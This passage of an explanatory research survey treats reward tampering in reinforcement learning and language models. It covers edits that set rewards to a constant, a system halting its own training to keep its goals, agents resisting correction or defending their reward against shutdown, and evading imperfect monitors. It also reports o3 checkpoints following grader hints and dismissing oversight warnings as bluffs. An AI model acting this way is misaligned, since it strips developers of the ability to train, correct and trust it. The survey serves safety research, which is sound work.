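The rollout that made the edit gains less as the edit affects more rollouts. Other rollouts on the same machine gain as much as it does, even if they failed the task, while rollouts that succeeded honestly on other machines lose. Over many groups, these accidental gains and losses should largely cancel out, as they do with coin-toss rewards. The edit keeps its advantage because it always comes with a high score, except in groups where every rollout scores high.

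How developers set up the environment can therefore determine what an edit teaches the model. If each rollout has its own fresh copy of the grading code, an edit changes only that rollout's score. The agent must repeat the edit in the next rollout to benefit again, and training can reinforce it each time. If all rollouts share one copy, a single edit changes every later score and repeating it adds nothing. Separate copies limit the damage from any one edit, but they also create the difference in scores between rollouts that lets GRPO reinforce it.

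Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give a more general account. They consider an agent that can add an offset to its feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises its score. An ordinary algorithm gives the offset to the action that caused it, so it favours pressing the button. The result changes if the action receiving the feedback, $k$, is sampled independently of the action that caused the offset, $c$. With $\delta$ for the designers' true approval of $k$ in state $s$, the average update is

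$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero for the same reason that a constant reward's average update is zero, so only the true approval remains. This holds only if the offset is the same for every action that might receive the feedback.

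Adding a number to every score is much less harmful than replacing every score with that number. If three of eight attempts succeed and an edit adds 100 to all the scores, the 1s and 0s become 101s and 100s, and honest successes still have an advantage of +1.29. If the edit instead sets every score to 100, the scores no longer show which attempts succeeded. Uesato and colleagues exclude such overwriting from their theory because it leaves the agent no approval to learn from.

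A constant reward shared by a whole group can still affect training in programs that treat equal-score groups specially, as the earlier method of invented rewards does. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests zero-padding, which adds imaginary scores of 0 to groups in which every response got the maximum. If an override gives all eight responses the maximum, one added zero gives each an advantage of about +0.35. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) tests a method for groups in which no response scores above 0. The method subtracts 0.1 instead of the group's mean, so if an edit left the reward function stuck at 0, every advantage would be negative, including the edit's. Even with a working grader, the method eventually made the model's choices more random and its responses 2.3 times as long as under ordinary GRPO. The developers kept the ordinary mean for their main training run.

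### When the constant first appears

If every rollout in a GRPO group gets the same reward, none of them is reinforced, even at first. A learned baseline takes time to adjust to the new rewards. If rewards have averaged 0.3 before an edit makes them all 1, every rollout at first gets an advantage of +0.7.

If the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the new reward at each update, the advantage after $n$ updates is $0.7 \times 0.9^n$. It halves roughly every seven updates and falls below 0.01 after 41. The advantages sum to 7, the same total as ten updates at the full +0.7.

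If the model makes the edit once, and the edit changes that rollout's own score, only one of these positive updates reinforces the edit. Because of the committal effect of a low baseline, the others reinforce whatever the model does next, which is mostly its usual behaviour, right or wrong. Developers who repeatedly restore the reward function without preventing further edits could unintentionally prolong the edit's reinforcement. After each repair, rewards average 0.3 again and the baseline falls back, so the next edit gets another +0.7.

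If a reward function is repaired after returning 1 for a long time, the baseline still predicts 1, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1. Until the baseline falls, training discourages wrong answers without reinforcing correct ones. If the function had been stuck at 0, the baseline after the repair would be 0, and correct answers would have an advantage of +1.

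Timing can also matter within a group. If a program scores each rollout as soon as it finishes and the constant appears halfway through, the rollouts that finish later get higher scores than most of the earlier ones. Long responses usually take more time, so the update would tend to favour longer responses.

### Edits that take effect later

Some edits cannot affect the current episode, for example because the trainer loads the reward code only when an episode starts. Suppose such an edit takes time that reduces the agent's current reward by 0.1, but raises the next episode's average reward from 0.3 to 1. REINFORCE weights the actions in an episode only by the rewards in that episode, so it discourages the edit even though the edit raises the total reward over the training run. If the return included the next episode, discounted by $\gamma$, the edit would increase the return whenever $0.7\gamma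 > 0.1$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.14.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether algorithms pursue such delayed gains. Their agent played a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma rather than editing code. At each step, it could defect, which raised its current reward by 0.5, or cooperate, which raised its next reward by 1. Always cooperating gives 0 per step, and always defecting gives −0.5. The discount factor was 0, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current reward. When trained with REINFORCE, it did so and learned to defect.

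Two other algorithms sometimes produced cooperation with the same rewards and discount factor. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating is likely to have a high reward at the time of comparison, so the program copies it. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. When they moved the learners among copies of the game, so that a different learner received each benefit, cooperation fell to near its normal level in most settings.

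With Q-learning, the other algorithm, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly defected just after defecting, with a reward of −0.5, and mostly cooperated just after cooperating, with a reward of 0. This correlation kept the estimated values of the two actions close together, although defecting always gave a higher reward at the current step than cooperating would have after the same previous action.

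Similar effects could reinforce a delayed edit to a reward function. For example, developers might start several training runs and continue the one with the highest reward. They would then favour a run in which the agent had edited the function earlier, even if no update within that run had reinforced the edit.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. An "intuitive episode" is a unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation. An "incentivized episode" is the period over which training pressures the model to care about consequences. The two can differ in length. Carlsmith thinks selection among whole models may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and recommends examining the training process in detail and running experiments.

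Developers can also lengthen the incentivized episode by giving the agent more tasks per episode. If an episode contains 20 tasks and an edit takes effect after the first, the other 19 add 19 × 0.7 = 13.3 to the return. Training that would discourage the edit in a one-task episode now reinforces it, provided the other rollouts in the comparison don't share the gain.

Files that survive between episodes can have a similar effect when the algorithm uses a critic. If the program treats the end of an episode as a truncation, it adds the critic's estimate of future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 1s is worth 10, while rewards that average 0.3 are worth 3. A critic that can observe the edited file could learn this difference. The edit would then raise the return by 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 at the last step of the episode in which the agent made it. Richard Ngo's post *Gradient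 hacking: definitions and examples* mentions a milder case, in which an agent leaves itself persistent notes, so the environment changes between episodes, contrary to the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning.

### A constant reward as a way to stop learning

Once the baseline has caught up, setting every reward to the same constant largely stops reward from changing the policy. A system that had its own goals and understood its training could in principle prefer this to avoid being changed, even if it didn't care about reward. This is an inference from more general arguments. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* argues that a system which only appears to share its training objective would have an incentive to stop training from modifying its real objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly observes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates.

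*Gradient hacking via actual hacking* discusses the closest published case, a system that halts its training by making the loss, and therefore the updates, very small. A commenter calls this overkill because a system that had taken over the computer would not need to keep the training process running. The reply is that halting the updates might be much easier than taking over the computer undetected.

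Gradient hacking usually means influencing one's own updates through one's behaviour. A common objection is that training will eventually change the parameters that produce this behaviour. Ngo expects this to happen unless the system can exploit local optima, which are parameter settings from which every small change makes the score worse. The objection would not apply if the system set the reward to the same constant for all behaviour, because no reward gradient would be left to change those parameters. To do this, the system would need access to the reward code or its inputs.

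Reward would not teach a model to make an edit that gives every rollout the same score, because every rollout would then have an advantage of zero. For the same reason, reward would not correct the edit. The motive would have to come from goals the model had already learned, combined with an understanding of how training works. Ngo expects such general reasoning to drive more and more of the behaviour of capable models.

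The stop would also be incomplete, because a penalty for departing from the reference model would keep pulling the policy back towards that model, which may lack the goals in question. Developers would have a good chance of noticing the override, since the rewards within every group would suddenly be identical, on easy and hard prompts alike. They could then repair the reward function and resume from an earlier copy of the weights, in which case the system would only have delayed its training.

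A network's behaviour can still change after its weights are fixed. A commenter in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* compares two networks that choose between a left and a right option. The first receives no input and learns to choose left. If the reward moves to the right after training ends, it continues to choose left. The second receives a record of its past rewards and has trained on tasks where the reward sometimes moves. It switches to the right after a few failures, although its weights no longer change. A constant reward would not update either network's weights, but the second could still respond to the rewards in its input.

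A policy can also deprive training of a signal without overriding the reward, by never varying its behaviour, because there are then no different behaviours to compare. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead addresses the motive to resist updates, with a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts them.

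## When a planning agent gains by changing its reward function

A planning agent uses a model of its environment to predict where each course of action leads, and takes the one with the highest predicted return. If the model includes the reward program, the agent can predict whether an edit to the reward function would increase its return. It can therefore choose an edit it has never tried, whereas training can reinforce an edit only after the agent has made one.

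Whether a planning agent gains by changing its reward function depends on which reward function it applies to the future it predicts. Suppose the parcel robot can use its first step to replace the delivery rule with a constant reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of ten steps, a robot that makes the edit and then keeps its parcel collects 1 on each of the nine remaining steps, for a discounted return of 5.51. Delivering on the third step under the original rule earns 0.81, so a robot that maximises observed reward makes the edit.

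Now suppose the robot scores both futures by the delivery rule it has at the start. The future with the edit scores 0, or 0.39 if the robot happens to deliver on the tenth step, so delivering at once is better. This is current-reward evaluation, which means judging future outcomes by the agent's current reward function, even if that function would later change. Most of the theory concerns idealised planners of these two kinds, and trained networks may not behave like either.

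### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2019) models the reward function as part of the environment. The observed reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is a parameter that determines the reward function implemented at that time. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ never changes. Both the agent's action and a user's corrections can affect the next value, $\Theta_{t+1}$.

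Only some changes to $\Theta_t$ count as tampering. Designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold, such as nobody changing the source code. In this model, tampering means influencing the function by breaking one of those conditions. The same sequence of states and actions could therefore count as tampering in one project and as normal operation in another.

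The paper's running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that parameter's sign. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

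Suppose the agent can get one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. Once everything is in place, its three main plans give these rewards per step:

| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around the user and gather the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user and gather the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walk around the user, flip the diamond parameter and gather everything | 3 | −1 |

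The plan that the designers want has the lowest observed reward. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything, as Everitt and colleagues also find. It should flip the diamond parameter before moving the diamond, because a diamond in the goal area gives a reward of −1 on every step until the parameter is flipped.

The edit takes time, so whether the agent gains from it depends on the length of the episode. If gathering the rocks takes 10 steps, and flipping the parameter and gathering everything takes 20, the undiscounted returns over $m$ steps are $2(m-10)$ and $3(m-20)$. The edit gives a higher return only if $m$ is greater than 40. In an episode of 30 steps, the agent would leave the parameter tiles alone but would still gain by walking around the user.

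Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives in general. In these diagrams, arrows run from the agent's decisions to whatever they may affect, and from there to the rewards. The agent can get more reward by influencing a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a reward. For an ordinary reward maximiser, one such chain runs from an action through the reward parameter to the next reward.

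A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, if the implemented function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the chain of arrows remains in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of analysis with measurements of behaviour, and observes that an incentive also has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

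### Scoring the future by today's function

At time $k$, an ordinary planner and one that uses current-reward evaluation maximise the expected values of different sums:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

In the sum on the right, the parameter keeps the value it has when the agent decides, so no later edit can raise the score directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this rule in 2007 for hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

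The rule does not determine how the agent behaves if its reward function changes anyway. The agent might push rocks into the goal area, have the function corrected, and then drag the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

A "TI-considering" agent predicts that its later actions will follow the reward function it has at that time. In the grid, it predicts that passing the user would make it collect diamonds, which its current function scores at −1 each. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. The reasoning that keeps it from giving itself a constant reward also makes it resist the designers' correction.

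A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It predicts the same future whether or not the user corrects it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It crosses the user's tile, receives the right parameters and gathers diamonds. This result depends partly on where the user stands, because the agent has no reason to seek the user out either. It would also walk over a parameter tile that lay on its shortest path. Everitt and colleagues therefore present the choice as a trade-off between protecting the reward function from accidents and letting the user change it.

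These conclusions assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The conclusions also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward parameter itself. For the TI-considering agent, the parameter must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might edit the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter write in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about the work, that they spell out such principles so that nobody has to guess which agents are safe.

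Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that expect to learn about their goal. One design treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If this agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It has a reason to make the evidence more informative, which is often desirable but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Because the agent never observes the intended rewards, it cannot learn from data how corrections relate to the intended function. It has to rely on its designers' assumptions, and if those are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction.

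In another design, the agent follows the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

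### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Some of these results have an earlier form. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that chooses two things at every step, an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function plays the part of the reward function here and gives a number between 0 and 1. The paper compares three ways of valuing an action:

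| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

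In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. This replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Utility is never more than 1, so no future can be worth more than an endless series of 1s, which the constant function provides whatever moves the agent makes. After the edit, the agent has no reason to win, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from reversing the edit.

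An ignorant agent doesn't account for its own modifications when it predicts what will happen. Everitt and colleagues prove that it values two plans equally if they differ only in a modification, so it may damage its own program by accident. A realistic agent playing a game foresees that it would stop trying to win if it made its utility function constant, and it counts that as a loss because it judges the change by its current function. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts still acts optimally by the original function. This guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

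Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even for ignorant agents. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties in favour of a modification.

The realistic agent in the 2016 paper is the same as the later paper's TI-considering agent. The ignorant agent, like the TI-ignoring one, uses its current function and expects to keep its current policy, so it is indifferent to being modified. The 2016 paper treats this indifference as a fault because the agent may harm itself, while the later paper treats it as useful because it lets a user correct the agent.

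The realistic agent may do more than resist correction. If its utility function changes as it learns what people want, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. The theorem further assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and that the environment does not react to modifications.

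### Deceiving the inputs

The chess result does not rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it reports a win. The utility function would be intact but would receive false information. The parcel robot has the same option if it can put a brick on the doormat. Its current delivery rule gives 1 for a brick, so a robot that applies that rule to its predictions has no reason to avoid using one.

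The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues models this kind of tampering separately, in a second version of the grid. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, while the reward parameter stays the same.

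Ring and Orseau described an extreme case in 2011, the delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the box as a function $d$ that the agent can place between the world and its senses. When the environment sends an observation $o_e$, the agent receives $d(o_e)$. A reinforcement learning agent reads its reward from its observations, so it can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 on every step. Its average reward outside the box is less than 1, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box. Their arguments are formal but, according to *Model-based Utility Functions*, not complete proofs.

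The agent can have reason to search for a box without being certain that one exists. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step from ordinary work and thinks a ten-step search has a 1% chance of finding a box. It would lose 6 in reward by searching, but gain 0.4 on every later step if it found one. Ignoring discounting, the search is worthwhile if more than 1,500 steps remain afterwards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, includes a scenario with the same incentive and describes taking over the reward signal as "almost by definition" rational for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

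An agent that wants to predict its observations should also use the box, because a program it wrote itself is easier to predict than the world. The case is less clear for an agent that seeks knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that if the box cannot produce truly random observations and the agent cannot predict the environment, the environment may be the better source of surprises. But curiosity is not a reliable protection. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of agents that can tamper, compares tampering to a "noisy TV" that researchers once gave to a curious agent along with control of the channels. Watching the television gave the agent reward but did not help with the task.

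Interference at the input can thus make the reward constant while the reward function still works. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion to the self-modification paper, expresses this as $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any interference and $r$ is the reward the agent observes. If the agent alters a sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ becomes a constant function.

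This kind of tampering can be less attractive if the agent and the reward function share a camera, because an agent that covers the lens also loses information it needs. Separate cameras remove this deterrent. Another deterrent, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that remembers taping pictures to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function interprets incorrectly.

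### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Current-reward evaluation requires a function that the agent can apply to the outcomes it predicts. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must learn what its reward depends on. If designers send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this.

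Suppose a clerk watches the door and types 1 on a keypad after each delivery. The robot could hypothesize that its reward depends on parcels reaching the door, or that it depends on the number typed. Every delivery so far fits both hypotheses. Their predictions differ only when the number typed doesn't match whether a parcel arrived, for instance if the robot types 1 itself without delivering a parcel. If it tries this, it receives a reward of 1, as the second hypothesis predicts.

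Concluding from this ambiguity that an advanced agent will intervene requires several premises. One is that the agent thinks of the keypad hypothesis. A person could easily do so, which makes the premise plausible for any agent that models the world as well as people do. A system that models only the positions on a game board could not represent a keypad.

The agent must also give the hypothesis enough probability to make it worth testing. If it starts with a strong enough bias towards explanations that involve parcels, it may never test the keypad. Designers might be able to build in such a bias, but the agent would not learn it from the reward data, which both hypotheses explain equally well.

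The expected gain from the test must also exceed the reward lost by running it. If the robot gives the keypad hypothesis a probability of 10%, and using the keypad would earn an extra 0.5 a step for 100 steps, the expected gain is 5, far more than the reward it loses by pausing to press a key. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes might still refuse, as might one that cares about parcels and not reward, even though it correctly predicts that it would receive the reward of 1. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses whether such systems actually optimise reward. The answer depends on what training produces.

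The agent must also have an available action that can change the reward. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, this premise fails for a simple AI with restricted actions, but internet access could make many complex actions available. For example, an agent that can send messages might persuade someone else to press the key.

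Finally, the agent has to succeed against people who try to stop it. The premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible, and Towards AI compares the contest to playing Go against AlphaGo. Unlike a Go player, however, developers can decide which actions their opponent has and shut it down before it is ready to act. The premise is strongest for an agent that already has wide access and whose developers do not suspect it.

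In an article for The Decoder, members of the team went further and wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This requires the agent to keep defending its reward after taking control of it. Suppose it receives 1 on every step until someone disconnects it, which happens with probability $q$ per step, and receives 0 after that. Its expected return is

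$$V = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-q)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, reducing $q$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the return from 91 to 500, so the agent has much to gain from better defences. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return rises only from 9.2 to 9.9. The formula also assumes that the agent counts disconnection as a loss, but Everitt and colleagues' self-modification paper allows for milder outcomes, in which an agent that has changed its utility function does not care whether anyone shuts it down.

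Cohen and colleagues examine several possible remedies and have concerns about each. A short planning horizon (myopia) reduces the gain from long-term control, as in the example with $\gamma = 0.9$. Risk aversion can make the experiment unattractive to the agent. An agent trained by imitation copies people instead of planning for reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from people's behaviour. A quantilizing agent picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions, so it seldom chooses an extreme one.

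### Expected gain and expected penalty

Developers may instead try to make misconduct unprofitable. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest version, let $G$ be the extra reward from breaking the rule, $p$ the probability of detection and $L$ the penalty. Breaking the rule has the higher expected reward when

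$$G > pL$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Success earns 1, and the penalty for a detected violation is 2. Following the rule has an expected reward of 0.4. If the monitor catches 40% of violations, breaking the rule has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and detection falls to 10%, that rises to 0.7. The agent gains by breaking the rule whenever detection is below 25%. More training can therefore make the agent less safe even though the rule, the monitor and the penalty stay the same, which is one of Baum's main points.

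A larger penalty lowers the break-even rate, but false alarms limit how much this helps. If the monitor also penalises a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, the condition becomes $G > (p - f)L$. With $f$ at 5% and $p$ at 10%, the penalty must be at least 10 to deter the agent in the example. An honest agent would then lose an average of 0.5 per attempt to false alarms, more than the 0.4 it earns.

Baum argues that reward optimisation can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate alignment training may not correct this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. A better monitor helps, but training can also make the agent better at evading it.

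Baum's analysis concerns breaking safety rules, but an edit to the reward function can change both sides of the comparison. The edit can make $G$ as large as the program allows and, if the penalty passes through the same program, set $L$ to 0. A maximiser of observed reward would then be deterred only by a penalty that arrived before the edit took effect or through a channel the agent could not alter. An agent using current-reward evaluation would still count the penalty if its present reward function included one.

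## Whether trained models pursue reward

A planner that maximises observed reward gains by fixing its reward at the maximum, but nobody gives a language model that aim. Training makes highly rewarded responses more likely, and any aims the model has result from that process. Researchers disagree about whether those aims include reward itself. If they do not, a trained model might have no reason to set its reward to the maximum, even if it could.

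### The dispute

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward affects a policy only through updates, which strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose the parcel robot's network recognises the door, turns towards it and receives a reward of 1. The update strengthens the recognising and the turning. The robot might later learn that replacing the delivery test with `reward = 1.0` would give it the maximum reward on every step. On Turner's account, knowing this would not by itself lead the robot to make the edit, because training has strengthened computations about doors and parcels and none about the reward. The robot would make the edit only if doing so served something it already pursued.

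The essay's weaker claim is that reward need not become an agent's goal. The CoinRun agent fits this claim well, since it ended up pursuing the end of the level rather than reward or the coin. The essay also makes the stronger prediction that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy from sampled rewards without predicting consequences. The essay therefore does not cover planners that search for the highest predicted reward.

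Critics answer that this limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself plans or that learns from the rewards in its input. The earlier network that switched from left to right after a few failures is an example of the second kind. A network of either kind may have a model of reward even though the training algorithm has none.

Language models also differ from robots in having read about graders and unit tests before they earn their first reward. Reasoning about the grader can therefore turn up in their early samples, where updates can strengthen it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If the grader rewards what the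 designers intended, a model that works out how it will be graded earns as much as one that simply does the task, and it earns more if the grader is flawed. Averaged over many environments, the updates should favour tracking the grader, unless the extra reasoning loses more reward than it gains.

Turner's side can reasonably reply that cheating doesn't prove a model pursues reward. Most of what people call reward hacking consists of unintended solutions, such as a program with the expected test outputs written into it. A model can learn to produce these out of habit, with no concept of reward, much as the CoastRunners agent learned to drive in circles. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and their definition of reward-seeking excludes the CoastRunners agent. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide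 its behaviour. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Under this definition, experiments can address the dispute by testing whether a model would behave differently if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

### A hint against an instruction

In one small environment, the model's task is to give a random odd number, but what looks like a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, concluded that it should give an even number and returned 4. This comes close to Turner's own test for a reward optimizer, in which the model must choose between doing the task and getting the reward.

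Researchers who studied o3's training had tried many variants of this conflict. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that humans would read its reasoning whenever it did. In some transcripts it dismissed the warning as a bluff.

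Højmark and colleagues also tested the early and late o3 checkpoints on a wider set of evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Each checkpoint therefore took such actions in at least 7% of transcripts without mentioning graders in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss some cases.

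Prompts are also easy to recognise as tests. Given a prompt in which the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated this as a test and wrote in the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looks loyal to the user even though its reason is reward-seeking.

### The grader gap

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs before the test by finetuning it on invented documents. The documents imitate style guides, news articles, meeting transcripts and other ordinary text. One set might describe how OpenAI's automatic code graders give higher scores to Python programs that build lists with comprehensions, a compact one-line form, while users prefer explicit loops. The documents describe only what the graders reward and what users prefer, because if they also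 showed AI models writing comprehensions, the finetuned model could copy those models.

Teaching a single preference was uninformative because a model could infer one party's preference from another's. In trial runs, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could likewise infer that users share the grader's taste. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a rival opposing preferences in every set of documents, and finetuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each party.

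Let $f$ be a feature such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ its alternative. $G_f$ means that the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the rival prefers the alternative. $R$ is the share of the model's outputs that have feature $f$. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the researchers define the grader gap as

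$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If one copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its programs when the grader wants them, and the other does so in 20% when the rival wants them, the gap is 70 percentage points. The gap is negative if the model follows the rival's preferences over the grader's. It is 0 if neither party influences the model or if both influence it equally, because the gap measures the grader's influence relative to the rival's.

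A feature that already appears in 98% of programs can rise by only 2 points, however much the model wants to please the grader. To compare such features with others, the researchers also compute the gap in log-odds. If $p$ is the first of the two rates in the grader gap and $q$ the second, this is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

They used three features of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at them. They compared the grader with language model users worldwide, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law, which a model has little reason to follow.

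### Models with known tendencies

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose tendencies they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking a real model is. They finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please in every comparison. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favour. On three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. Changes in the gap therefore seem more trustworthy than its sign.

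A harder check came from two models that the researchers had not made. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files, a form of reward tampering. This table gives their grader gaps for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Rival | Original | After learning to tamper |
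|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi had, which agrees with these figures.

The result for gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain if the model learned only to edit test files. The invented documents never mention that exploit, and learning to edit files gives the model no reason to write lists the way a grader likes them. Training on one narrow kind of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general. The evidence for Kimi is weaker because its gap rose much less, and the comparisons on one of the other evaluations were too noisy to show a clear increase.

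### The trend during o3's training

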